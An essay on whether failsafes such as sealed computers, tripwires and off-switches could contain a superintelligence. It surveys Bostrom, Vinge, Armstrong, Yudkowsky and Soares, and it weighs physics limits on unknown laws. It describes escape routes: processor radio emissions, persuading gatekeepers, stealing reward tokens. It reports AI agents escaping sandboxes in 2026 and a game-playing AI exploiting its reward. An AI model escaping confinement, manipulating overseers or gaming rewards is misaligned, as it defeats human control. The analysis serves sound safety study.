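# Can humans build a failsafe against a superintelligent AI that knows science we do not?

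## Failsafes, superintelligence and three kinds of human ignorance

A failsafe is a part of a machine that brings the whole machine to a safe state when something else in it breaks. Writers on artificial intelligence have asked since the 1950s whether people could keep similar control over a machine that out-thinks them. One argument that they could not is that a sufficiently intelligent AI might know science that its builders do not, and could then act through effects that none of their safeguards were designed to handle. This argument conflates several kinds of human ignorance, and a safeguard holds up better under some of them than others.

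### What a failsafe does

The air brake on a train is an especially good example of a failsafe. A pipe full of compressed air runs the length of the train, and each carriage has its own tank of air. When the pressure in the pipe drops, a valve on each carriage lets the air in the tank push the brakes on. The train therefore stops if a hose bursts, a coupling breaks or a passenger pulls the emergency handle.

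The designer did not have to list those causes beforehand, only to know that each of them ends in a loss of pressure. The brake responds only to pressure, so it covers any danger, foreseen or not, that lowers the pressure. But if somebody shuts a valve halfway along the pipe, the carriages behind it keep their pressure when the driver brakes, and their brakes stay off.

In the debate about AI, a failsafe is a technical safeguard meant to stop or confine an AI system whatever else goes wrong. The oldest candidate is the off-switch. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 suggestion that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing worried that people would feel humbled even so, but he did not ask whether the switch would work. Another candidate is the sealed computer, a machine with no network connection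 in a room or metal cage that blocks signals. Operators could also limit the AI to printing "yes" or "no", or install a trigger that automatically cuts the power when a sensor or test detects something alarming.

Sealed computers and restricted outputs both aim to contain an AI system, which means limiting its effects on the world to channels its operators have chosen. They have the same strength and weakness as the train brake. A metal cage blocks radio signals whether or not anyone guessed what the AI would transmit, but it doesn't block a route that nobody thought of.

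### Superintelligence, and two ways to control it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined a superintelligence as a system that greatly outperforms humans cognitively in virtually every domain of interest, so a chess program that beats every human player does not qualify.

No AI system in public view in October 2026 is superintelligent. *Research acceleration* (September 2026), from OpenAI, reports an "automated research intern" that does well-defined research tasks of a few days' length under human direction, while people still set the priorities. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, said in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that it was not claiming even general intelligence for OpenAI's strongest released model. Systems at this level have nevertheless broken out of their sandboxes, as OpenAI's agents did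 in 2026.

Bostrom sorted the ways of controlling a superintelligence into two groups. Capability control limits what an AI system can do, as the sealed computer does. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals so that it does not seek harmful outcomes. Programming it with ethical rules, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, is one attempt at this. The philosopher John Danaher, who summarised Bostrom's chapter on control for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, adds that in Bostrom's view controls of either kind must be in place before the AI becomes superintelligent, because it may be too late to impose them afterwards.

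All the failsafes above are forms of capability control. They are attractive because they should contain even an AI that wants to escape, so nobody has to get its motives right first.

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) lists Bostrom's four forms of capability control, including boxing, stunting and tripwiring. Boxing restricts the AI's sensors and its means of acting. Stunting gives it slow hardware or poor data. Bostrom saw a dilemma here, because a heavily stunted AI is just another dumb program, while a lightly stunted one may overcome its handicap. Tripwiring shuts the AI down automatically when certain triggers occur. These could include radio signals detected around the box, a jump in ability on regular tests, or changes in how the AI represents its goals, detected by a monitor inside the program.

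The remaining form, incentives, makes the AI depend on a reward that humans hand out. Bostrom imagines an AI that values only certain secret number sequences, which its keepers store securely and release one at a time. The first sequence supplies 99% of all the satisfaction the AI could ever have, the next supplies 99% of what is left, and so on, so the AI cares about little beyond the next one. If it believes that misbehaving carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next sequence, and that good behaviour keeps the risk below 1%, it does better to behave. Bostrom doubted the scheme on other grounds, such as that the AI might come to distrust the people who hold the rewards, but the 2% is also a weak point. An AI that knew a way into the store that its keepers had never thought of would estimate a much lower risk from theft, and stealing the sequences could then be its better option.

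Later writers have kept the division but refined it. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Option control* starts from the idea that an agent's options depend on both its abilities and its surroundings. People can therefore limit an AI's options by weakening it or by changing its surroundings, for example by unplugging its network cable. Bostrom's term "capability control" covers both methods.

### Unknown laws, unknown consequences and conceptual closure

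An unknown law is a regularity of nature that no human has yet discovered. A family who drank from uranium glass in 1880 could not have learned from any textbook that the glass was radioactive, because Henri Becquerel did not discover radioactivity until 1896. Thinking harder would not have helped them much, because they needed an observation that nobody had made.

An unknown consequence is an effect that follows from known laws but that nobody has worked out or noticed. For example, anyone can learn in a minute how the faces of a Rubik's Cube turn, and it has no hidden parts. The cube went on sale in the 1970s, but researchers did not prove until 2010, using a great deal of computer time, that twenty moves are enough to solve it from any position. Enough thought closes this kind of gap in knowledge without any new observation, so an AI in a locked room with no instruments might close it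 too.

A truth is subject to conceptual closure if human minds could not grasp it even if someone explained it. A dog, for example, can learn that a suitcase in the hall means its owner is leaving, but no explanation will teach it what a mortgage is. People disagree about whether any truths are beyond humans in this way, and clear examples are hard to find because we could not understand them.

It matters which of these an argument relies on, because experiments reduce the number of unknown laws and calculation reduces the number of unknown consequences, but neither would help with conceptual closure. Much of the literature does not depend on such closure. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, uses "strong cognitive uncontainability" to describe an agent with strategies that people would not recognise as effective, even on seeing them, until someone told them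 further facts. Not knowing a law of nature would be enough to put people in that position.

Failing to predict a cleverer opponent is another kind of ignorance. A beginner playing a grandmaster can't predict the next move, but if she knows the rules, she knows every legal move in advance. She can also rely on some facts absolutely. For example, a bishop that starts on a light square will never reach a dark one, however brilliant the player who moves it. A defence based on this fact doesn't require her to predict the grandmaster's plans, but a rule she has never heard of can undo a defence of this type. Many beginners first learn of the *en passant* capture this way. It lets a pawn take an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares to stand beside it. The beginner loses her pawn because she didn't know the capture was possible, not because her opponent out-calculated her.

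Skill still matters, because a skilled opponent looks for gaps in a failsafe. Yudkowsky argues in *Dreams of Friendliness* that barriers work much better on boiling water than on minds faster and smarter than one's own. Unlike steam, an AI that wanted to get out would study the barrier for as long as it took. But it could find only gaps that exist, and a designer who knew every relevant rule could in principle build a barrier without any. The argument from unknown science is that no human designer knows every relevant rule.

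### The worry from Good to Bostrom

That argument is rare in the early literature on machines beyond human control. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is such an activity, so the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A Gizmodo article points out that people who quote the passage usually drop this proviso, along with the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. The proviso is strange because the instructions for control would come from the machine being controlled. Good's definition doesn't cover how a machine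 that wasn't docile would get free, and it involves no undiscovered science.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described how a confined superintelligence could escape. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could hold superhuman machines under rules or in physical confinement and use their results safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He compared the machine to a person confined at home, with a limited data link to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he wrote, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Ten years of the prisoner's thinking would take a little over five minutes on the masters' clock.

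The prisoner in this story need not know any physics that his jailers lack, because he has time and they take his advice. Jailers who never acted on his advice would be safe from this trick, but they would also have no use for him. Vinge thought rules inside the machine's mind would have a similar problem, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, which competition would favour.

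Vinge called greater speed alone "weak superhumanity". He contrasted it with "strong superhumanity", which he found hard to describe, and asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight. This is close to conceptual closure, with people in the dog's place. But Vinge used the comparison to suggest how alien the world after such machines would be, and he based his case against confinement on speed and persuasion.

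In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) considered an "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions. They found that even this AI, the most confined that would still be of some use, presents considerable challenges. In a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong argued that a well-designed physical box would leave the AI no way out except social engineering, meaning talking or tricking its keepers into releasing it. He cited experiments in which Yudkowsky played the boxed AI and a volunteer gatekeeper stood to receive $10 for keeping him in. Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three of five games. Five games between humans for small stakes are weak evidence about superintelligence, but they do count against the idea that no sensible gatekeeper would ever open the box.

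One of Armstrong's remedies was to limit how much the AI could communicate. An AI that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" sends at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per answer. A thousand answers therefore hold about as much information as two hundred characters of plain text, which would make persuasion slow. For the box, he preferred crude barriers to clever ones, since an AI might hack an advanced lock with a blinking light, but an AI without limbs could not break down a wall.

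Armstrong called the effects of such physical measures "well understood". This conflicts with the argument from unknown science, because if some unnoticed effect offers a way through the wall, nobody understands the wall well enough. He did allow for deep ignorance about dealing with the AI itself. He warned that a superintelligence could infer far more from its keepers' questions than they could measure, so they would make errors "we couldn't even know we had committed". It might also offer them brilliant technology containing undetectable "poison pills". Both are cases of unknown consequences, and both arise through the channel that the keepers opened on purpose.

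In his book, Bostrom extended this doubt to physical containment. He noted that an AI in a sealed computer could generate radio waves by shuffling electrons inside its processors, and use them to manipulate other devices. A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks such waves, might prevent this. Danaher, in the IEET summary, asks how many of his readers had thought of the radio problem before he mentioned it. The example illustrates that a physical box may have weaknesses its designers have not noticed, and may give them a false sense of security. Bostrom likewise suspected that an AI allowed to study only peptide chemistry could still work out a good deal about the rest of the world, because the data may bear on other fields in ways that people do not fully understand.

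Like Vinge and Armstrong before him, Bostrom worried about gullible gatekeepers. On the physical side, he added the possibility of unknown consequences of known laws, but not of unknown laws. The radio example relies on electromagnetism that physicists had worked out before 1900, and it can be countered with a metal cage once somebody has thought of it.

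## The argument step by step

Bostrom had discussed overlooked consequences of known laws of nature. Yudkowsky went further, to laws that the people in charge do not know at all, and used an air conditioner to explain the idea.

### The air conditioner and the tenth century

Suppose someone asked a tenth-century woman how people a thousand years later might cool their houses. She would understand the problem and could suggest some clever answers, such as building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. But she could not suggest the air conditioner, even if she thought faster, because it relies on physical laws she has never heard of.

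In outline, an air conditioner squeezes a gas, which makes the gas hot, and lets that heat escape outdoors. Then it lets the gas expand, which makes it colder than it was at the start, and the cold gas cools the room. An electric motor drives the cycle. If the woman were given an exact blueprint, she could see a loop of pipe and a pump, but she couldn't learn from the drawing that squeezing a gas heats it, or that a current in a wire can turn a shaft. As far as she can tell, the device just pushes something around a pipe, so she would prefer the stream. She wouldn't expect the machine to work until somebody had explained those two facts.

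In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. In the strong form, which the air conditioner illustrates, the agent knows facts that people don't, so they would not recognise in advance that some of its strategies would work. The agent also needs an available option that uses those facts. A modern refrigeration engineer in a bare tenth-century prison cell could not use their knowledge of compressors to cool it.

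The words "in advance" matter because if the woman switched the machine on, she would feel cold air within minutes and could then start to learn why. She is missing a fact rather than suffering from conceptual closure. That is harmless in house cooling, but someone guarding an AI might first learn of the missing fact when the AI uses it to escape.

How uncontainable an agent is depends on the domain. No agent is uncontainable at tic-tac-toe. The game has fewer than six thousand legal positions, and people can learn to play it perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against them. At chess, a novice can't imagine every move a strong program might play, but she knows it won't knock over the board. Chemistry also seems to set firm limits. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes the example that even an arbitrarily smart agent should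 not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents, because chemists know the rules and where they come from.

Yudkowsky says the tic-tac-toe case holds only if the agent can act on nothing but the board. If a program could turn some of its transistors into a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player, it would have options that the rules of the game do not list. Similarly, a sealed computer is a physical object with billions of transistors and people walking around it, though programmers may describe it as a small formal game with a few permitted inputs and outputs.

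### Four premises

Written out as premises, the argument against failsafes runs as follows.

1. A failsafe blocks only the routes in its designers' model.
2. Reality contains usable routes outside that model.
3. A superintelligence could discover one of them from inside its confinement.
4. It could use that route, and would have a reason to.

Therefore nobody can rely on the failsafe. A "route" here is any chain of causes from the AI's computations to an effect its operators have not allowed.

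The same argument can be stated with sets. Let *R* be the set of routes that exist and *M* the set of routes that the designers have modelled. The difference, *R* \ *M*, contains the routes that nobody has modelled. For one designer of a sealed computer, *M* might contain the network cable, the USB port and the gullible operator. Radio waves from the processor are in *R* \ *M* until she reads about them in Bostrom. They then move into *M*, and she buys a metal cage to block them. Each such discovery makes *R* \ *M* smaller, but she can't list what remains in it, because listing a route would put it in *M*. She therefore can't tell by inspection whether anything remains.

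Premise 1 is too strong. The train brake also handles faults its designer never imagined, and a cage meant to block one kind of radio signal also blocks many others. So let *B* be the set of routes that the failsafe blocks, including any that nobody modelled. The failsafe has a hole only if *R* contains a route that is not in *B*. The argument still works after this correction, but it now needs a route that is both unforeseen and unblocked. A designer who picks broad barriers makes such routes rarer without foreseeing them.

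The claim that reality contains unmodelled routes can mean three things, some much stronger than others. Designers may have overlooked an effect that any physicist knows, which happens often but which better-informed designers could avoid. They may also have missed an unknown consequence of known laws, which they would need new calculations to find, or an unknown law, which they would need new experiments to discover. Someone who supports the claim with examples of overlooked textbook physics, and then concludes that no designer could ever do better, has changed the meaning of "unmodelled" partway through the argument. People usually argue for unknown laws by induction from past scientific revolutions, each of which showed that the accepted physics was incomplete.

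Another common objection is that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. *We'd Lose*, an online companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lists it among the objections the book answers. The objection is true, but it doesn't contradict the premise, which requires only that humans don't know some of those laws or some of their consequences.

The air conditioner example gives little support to the claim that an AI could discover a route from inside its confinement. The people who worked out how gases and electric currents behave had several centuries to experiment with pumps, magnets and furnaces. A confined AI has only the data its operators gave it and the behaviour of its own hardware. This might be enough to find unknown consequences of known laws. To find an unknown law, the AI would need an observation that distinguishes the true law from its rivals. Either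 people already recorded that observation and misread it, or the AI would have to make it with its own circuits.

The AI must be able to use the route as well as discover it. A program running on a server could not use a law whose effects appear only at the energies of a particle accelerator. If *D* is the set of routes that the AI could discover and *U* is the set that it could use with the means at hand, then the failsafe is vulnerable when at least one route is in *R*, *D* and *U* but not in *B*. The AI must also want to take that route. Motivation selection is a possible objection to the argument here, since an AI with the goals its builders intended might have no reason to leave. But a failsafe is meant to hold even when motivation selection has failed.

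### Might fail, will probably fail, cannot be built

"Nobody can rely on the failsafe" could mean that the failsafe might fail, that it will probably fail, or that nobody could build one that works.

If nobody can rule out the argument's premises, then a failsafe might fail. This conclusion is modest, and the same is true of every bridge and bank vault. It matters more here because the possible loss is so large and because a superintelligence would be searching for flaws in the failsafe.

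Showing that a failsafe will probably fail requires estimating how likely each premise is to be true. If, for illustration, each of the last three premises has an even chance of being true given that the ones before it are, the chance that all three are true is one in eight. If each has a nine in ten chance, it is about 73%. The number of routes also matters, because an AI needs only one. If there were a hundred routes, each with an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But routes that rely on new physics are not independent, because they would all fail if the accepted account of ordinary matter turned out to be complete.

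To show that nobody could build a working failsafe, one has to show that *every* possible design leaves open some route the AI could find and use. An unmodelled route out of one box is not enough, because a different box might block it, perhaps by luck.

Yampolskiy offers a proof that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If she could, she could make the same decisions herself and would be equally smart, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. He concludes that this unpredictability permanently rules out "100% safe AI", though people can still strive for safer AI. That conclusion also requires the premise that safety depends on predicting the AI's particular actions. The chess beginner who relied on the colour of a bishop's squares did not need to predict her opponent's moves. The proof therefore gives some reason for modesty about forecasts, but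 it doesn't show that every barrier can be breached.

Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater, who wrote a report on the question for the research organisation RAND, accept that perfect containment may never exist but think safeguards could be good enough. In their summary, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, they imagine two people exchanging a message that an AI is trying to read. The AI's assumed abilities grow from finding stored keys to "inventing new physics". The two people respond by moving their keys offline, adding metal shielding, adopting encryption meant to withstand quantum computers and finally using a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and used only once.

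The one-time pad is a good choice against unknown science, up to a point. For every possible message of the right length, some key would have produced the same scrambled text, and all keys are equally likely. The scrambled text alone therefore reveals nothing about the message except its length, whatever physics the AI knows. But the key also exists as marks on paper or charges in a chip, and the AI might use new physics to read those. Vermeer and Heitzenrater claim only that such layers of defense force the attacker to use more time and energy and make detection more likely. If they are right, people can build a useful failsafe, even though it might fail.

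### Why the claim is hard to test formally

A mathematical model of whether an AI could get round the restrictions placed on it might settle the matter. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked what such a model would have to contain. They examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true or whether such extreme optimisation is achievable. They set out a representative argument for the hypothesis and work out what a model must include before it can be used to test whether the argument is sound.

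Their fourth premise, A4, is that restrictions on a sufficiently powerful agent will fail by default. They give four ways this could happen, using the example of a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot might persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot that the orders do not cover, or rub out the chalk. The fourth way, A4.4, is that it does something its makers did not foresee, such as finding a trick that "hacks" the human overseer into withdrawing the order. They base A4.4 on the claim that people do not fully understand fundamental physics or know all the implications of the physical laws they know.

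So A4.4 combines unknown laws with unknown consequences, and its examples include both. Seeing through walls with Wi-Fi signals and the row hammer attack on computer memory rely on long-established physics, while nuclear weapons rely on physics that nobody knew in 1890. A4.4 is also only one of four alternatives. If physics held no more surprises, the other three would still hold, and so would the wider argument about safeguards.

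Each premise yields a condition that models must meet. The condition for A4.4, labelled NC4.4, is that the model's environment must allow for dynamics that the agent's designer did not know about. The boat-racing video game *Coast Runners* meets this condition to a limited degree, because an AI playing the game found that it could go round in circles instead of racing, which its designers had not intended. Simulations whose designers rule out the exploitation of bugs usually fail it. A model that fails NC4.4 could still be informative about one of the other three ways round a restriction, but it could not test the argument from unknown science.

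An environment rich enough to surprise its designer tends to be too complex for rigorous proofs about what the AI would do. To prove such a theorem, a team of excellent experts must be able to find the near-optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is near-optimal. This is possible for simple toy problems and some variants of poker, but not for the real world or even a simulation of it that runs on Newton's physics.

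Kovarik and colleagues point out that a modeller could meet NC4.4 by adding hidden dynamics and keeping them secret from the agent's designer. That might show how an AI exploits a hidden route once one exists. But the modeller would have decided how many hidden routes to include and how easy they were to find, and those are the quantities in dispute. Their framework also requires an honest attempt to match reality. They say a made-up number would not pass, and nobody knows how to make an honest attempt at matching undiscovered physics.

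The alternative is to experiment, but testing a superintelligence directly means building one before we know whether it is safe. They therefore raise the possibility that extinction caused by AI is "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the risk is real. They also suggest splitting the question into smaller parts and studying each with a manageable model. The four premises above can be split in the same way. For instance, without building a superintelligence, researchers can measure how often existing optimisers stumble on effects that nobody modelled.

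### The version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) give the best-known recent statement of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They ask the reader to imagine Aztec warriors watching the first Spanish ship approach. One warrior suspects that the strangers are more dangerous than so few people would normally be, and his friend demands to know exactly how they could win. If the warrior somehow guessed that they could point a stick at people and make them fall over dead, his friend would dismiss the idea as fantasy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to win a conflict with humanity in much the same way, by methods that people did not know were possible.

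The example then changes from an air conditioner to a simple refrigerator, whose plans somebody sends back a thousand years to a blacksmith. It uses ordinary air, a way to seal and compress it, and tepid water to carry off the heat. The blacksmith could build it himself and would still be surprised when cold air came out. The refrigerator suits the argument about failsafes better than the air conditioner because the blacksmith already has the materials and skills he needs and lacks only knowledge of a physical law. If there are similar laws that we don't know, an AI might be able to use them with ordinary equipment.

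Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend much on fundamental physics, however. They concede that physics may offer no great superweapons that an AI could build with only social media followers and hired hands. They put more weight on biology, where scientists know the physical rules that govern molecules but often can't work out the consequences, like a beginner who knows the rules of chess but can't foresee how a game will go. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another of the book's online companions, uses algae as proof that known physics allows remarkable machines. An alga is a solar-powered factory a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that copies itself in less than a day, and human engineers can't yet design anything like it from scratch.

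The other domain Yudkowsky and Soares stress is the human mind. Vision scientists can now devise optical illusions that nobody could have invented fifty years ago, because they have learned how the visual cortex processes colour and motion. Nobody understands memory or reasoning nearly as well. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether a superintelligence could create "memory illusions", which might make an employee remember an instruction her boss never gave, or "reasoning illusions", which reliably lead people into a particular error. They answer, "Maybe, maybe not." They add that their case does not depend on it, then describe attacks that use better-understood science.

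Biology and psychology are mostly cases of unknown consequences, so an AI could make progress on them by thinking, even inside a box. To use the results, it would need some effect on the outside world, because a laboratory has to make a new protein and a memory illusion has to reach somebody's eyes or ears. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly have in mind an AI with an internet connection, which can order proteins by post and talk to millions of people. A sealed computer that prints only "yes" or "no" can do neither unless its keepers act on its answers. Their version of the argument is therefore strongest against loosely confined systems, and it is weaker against a strict box than the slogan about unknown methods suggests.

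### A mechanism nobody can name

Critics have found this too speculative. Neil Chilson, reviewing the book for *Reason* in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), complains that it supports an extraordinary claim with "a daisy chain of thought experiments" rather than the extraordinary evidence such a claim needs. A critic could go further and call the argument from unknown science unfalsifiable, because it names no mechanism that an experiment could rule out. If a box held an AI for ten years, a believer could still say that the AI was not clever enough yet, or was waiting for a better opportunity.

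Yudkowsky and Soares report that some people feel the two of them are cheating, as in a child's game of pretend. They reply that something can happen even if nobody can describe beforehand how it would. The ship carried guns even though no Aztec could have explained how guns work. If somebody could name the mechanism, it would no longer be unknown, and the designers would add it to their model and block it. In an example from the book, researchers recovered a 378-bit secret key from a Samsung phone by filming the power light of a speaker connected to the same USB hub. Most people would have dismissed the idea beforehand, but now that the mechanism is known, a strip of tape over the light blocks it.

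This reply is right that the lack of a named mechanism is not evidence against the argument, but it is not evidence for the argument either. Someone who claims that burglars can open any safe by some unknown method could give the same reply, and that would not be a good reason to stop using safes. The Aztec story persuades partly because the reader already knows that the ship had guns. Many other strange ships have reached foreign shores carrying nothing that the locals would have thought impossible.

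The book also cites a prediction that did name its mechanism. In a scenario Yudkowsky sketched in 2006, a superintelligence works out how carefully chosen proteins fold. Critics called this fantasy, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold programs, which are far from superintelligent, later predicted the shapes of most natural proteins. Yudkowsky took a real risk of being wrong and was right, but protein folding is an unknown consequence of known physics, so his success is little evidence of how many unknown laws there are.

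We can have evidence about surprises in general without being able to name the next one. An ecologist who keeps catching new species of beetle in a forest can estimate how many species she has yet to catch, even though she can't describe them. Many probably remain if almost every trap brings in a new species, and few if a thousand traps in a row bring in only familiar ones. We can similarly test the claim that reality contains usable routes outside the designers' model. The claim gains support if careful people keep finding unmodelled effects in systems they thought they understood, and loses support if strong optimisers attack such systems for years and find only familiar weaknesses. Neither result would be conclusive, because a superintelligence might find things that weaker searchers miss.

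The charge of unfalsifiability is also stronger against some conclusions than others. Anyone who says that a failsafe will probably fail, or that nobody can build one, is making a positive claim and needs evidence for it. Someone who says only that it might fail is asking the designer for evidence that it won't. This is an ordinary demand in engineering, where the builder of a dam has to show that it will hold even if nobody downstream can say where it would crack.

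## Whether unknown physics could matter inside a data centre

The argument against failsafes depends on there being usable routes outside the designers' model. In its boldest version, those routes rely on undiscovered laws of nature. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll argues that physicists already know all the laws underlying everyday life, which leaves no room for undiscovered ones in the places where people live and work. A data centre contains ordinary materials such as silicon, copper and chilled air, so it falls well within his claim.

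Carroll thinks physics is far from finished. Nobody knows what dark matter is, and he expects physicists to find new particles and forces. He claims only that none of these will change our account of how ordinary matter behaves under ordinary conditions. He thinks the Core Theory is enough to explain that behaviour. The Core Theory is physicist Frank Wilczek's name for the Standard Model, which covers the known particles and the forces between them, combined with Einstein's theory of gravity wherever gravity is fairly weak.

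### Calculating without knowing everything

*Counting operators in Effective Field Theories* (2022) opens with the question "How can we calculate anything without knowing everything?" A plumber, for example, can work out how fast water will run through a pipe from the water's density and viscosity, without knowing that water consists of molecules. The molecules affect the flow only through those two numbers, which she can measure. She would need to know more about the molecules only if her pipe were a few molecules wide.

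An effective field theory applies this idea to particles. In quantum physics it takes more energy to probe finer detail, so the energy per particle plays the part of the pipe's width. Physicists choose an energy Λ, called the cutoff, and describe only what happens below it. Whatever happens above it, known or unknown, can affect low energies in two ways. It can shift the values of constants such as the electron's mass, which physicists measure anyway. It can also add a series of corrections, whose sizes are roughly

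c × (E/Λ)ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

where E is the energy of the particles involved and c is a number that physicists expect to be somewhere near 1. If E is far below Λ, the corrections all but vanish.

Carroll puts the cutoff at 10¹¹ electronvolts because experiments at the Large Hadron Collider have thoroughly explored collisions between individual particles up to about that energy. An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from one volt, so a processor running at about one volt gives each electron roughly one electronvolt. Breaking the bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 electronvolts. For a process at 10 electronvolts, E/Λ is 10⁻¹⁰, so the largest correction would be about one part in ten billion and the next about one part in 10²⁰.

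The energy of each particle matters here, not the total. A large data centre may draw hundreds of megawatts, but it spreads that power over so many electrons that none gets much energy. The most energetic particles in the building are probably cosmic rays, which typically reach the ground with a few billion electronvolts. They occasionally flip a bit in a computer's memory, but most are also below the cutoff, and an AI has no way to aim them.

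### Where a new particle or force would have shown up

So far this covers only known particles and forces. An unknown particle might also drift through the building and interact with the atoms in it. Suppose such a particle, X, can bounce off an electron. A rule of quantum field theory called crossing symmetry ties the likelihood of that bounce to the likelihood that an electron and its antiparticle meet and turn into an X and an anti-X. A powerful enough collider can therefore make any particle that can push ordinary matter around.

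An X would leave no track in a detector, but it would give other particles an extra way to decay. Physicists at the Large Electron-Positron Collider near Geneva looked for such extra decays in the Z boson, a heavy, short-lived particle. They expressed the result as the number of kinds of neutrino that the Z could decay into, and got 2.9840 ± 0.0082. Three kinds are known, so the result rules out a fourth that the Z could decay into. Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ electronvolts interacts with ordinary matter even as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, although about ten trillion cross every square centimetre of a person's body each second, only about one interacts with an atom in the body in a lifetime.

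Colliders could have missed heavier particles, but these would have to be rare, or together they would outweigh all the dark matter. For a particle with a mass of 10¹¹ electronvolts, the limit is about three per litre of space, compared with more than 10²² molecules in a litre of air.

The remaining possibility is a field whose particles are too feeble to detect one by one but which adds up to a force, as gravity does. Physicists look for such a "fifth force" by checking whether the attraction between two objects departs from Newton's law. They usually write the energy of the attraction as

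V(r) = V_N(r) × [1 + α e^(−r/λ)],

where V_N(r) is Newton's value at distance r, α is the strength of the new force compared with gravity, and λ is the distance over which it dies away. The main instrument is the torsion balance, in which a mass hangs from a thin fibre and an extra force from a second mass nearby would twist it. Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki (2026), in *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law*, review the results. In one torsion balance, at the University of Washington, the gap between the two masses was only 52 micrometres, about half the thickness of a sheet of paper. Torsion balances have ruled out any new force of about gravity's strength with a range above 38.6 micrometres, at 95% confidence, according to *Scalaron dark matter dynamics* (2025).

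The table combines that limit with those that Carroll and Murata and colleagues give for other distances.

| Range of the new force | Greatest strength still allowed | Main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 centimetre | One ten-thousandth of gravity | Torsion balances |
| 1 millimetre | One thousandth of gravity | Torsion balances |
| 39 micrometres | About equal to gravity | Torsion balances |
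| 1 micrometre | A billion times gravity, or 10⁻²⁷ of electromagnetism | Torsion balances and measurements of tiny forces between close surfaces |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom's width) | One millionth of electromagnetism | Scattering of slow neutrons |

The limits on a new force weaken at short range because small objects attract each other only weakly and stray electric forces swamp the measurement. Carroll argues that the same stray forces would swamp the new force in everyday life. Gravity between two protons is about 10³⁶ times weaker than the electric force between them, so a force a billion times stronger than gravity would still be about 10²⁷ times weaker than the electric force.

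Carroll, though, asks whether a new force could noticeably affect everyday objects. An AI would need a much smaller effect to send a message out. Radio signals carry messages without noticeably moving objects, so a sealed computer might in principle leak information through an effect that Carroll would rightly call negligible. But radio signals are useful because people have built receivers for them. Two one-kilogram blocks ten centimetres apart attract each other by gravity with a force of less than seven billionths of a newton, and one ten-thousandth of that is less than the weight of a red blood cell. No ordinary phone or network switch outside the computer would respond to such a small force. The AI would have to get somebody to build a detector before it could communicate this way, so it would already need another way of influencing people.

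### Earlier ages were wrong about physics

People have been confident about physics before. *Physics of Everyday Life* (2019), a post on a computer science blog, suggests that leading thinkers in many periods, such as the ancient Greeks and the physicists after Newton, would have made Carroll's claim. In 1894 the American physicist Albert Michelson said that most of the grand underlying principles of physics seemed firmly in place. Within three years other physicists had discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron. The general argument, which philosophers call the pessimistic meta-induction, is that most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so today's probably will too.

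The usual answer is that new theories have kept the old predictions wherever people had tested them. Einstein replaced Newton's force of gravity with curved spacetime, yet his theory changes the predicted orbit of Mercury by only 43 seconds of arc per century, or about a hundredth of a degree, and engineers still build bridges with Newton's equations. Frank Wilczek (2015), in *Physics in 100 Years*, expects the same of the Core Theory. He writes that physicists will add to it but "its core will persist", because they have already tested it more accurately, and under more extreme conditions, than chemistry or engineering requires.

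Carroll adds that nobody could tell from Newton's theory where it would fail. It failed for strong gravity, but it could also have failed for very weak gravity, high speeds or antimatter. An effective field theory does specify where it can be trusted, which is at energies well below the cutoff.

However, new physics could defeat a failsafe even if it left the old predictions intact. When Becquerel discovered radioactivity, nobody had to revise the optics of uranium glass, which people used as tableware. But uranium also gave off rays that passed through black paper and fogged photographic plates, and a box designed in 1880 to keep light in would have let those rays out. Carroll answers this worry with the results from colliders and torsion balances. Physicists in 1880 had no comparable way to search for everything that might interact with ordinary matter, which is a good reason to think today's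 confidence is better founded than Michelson's.

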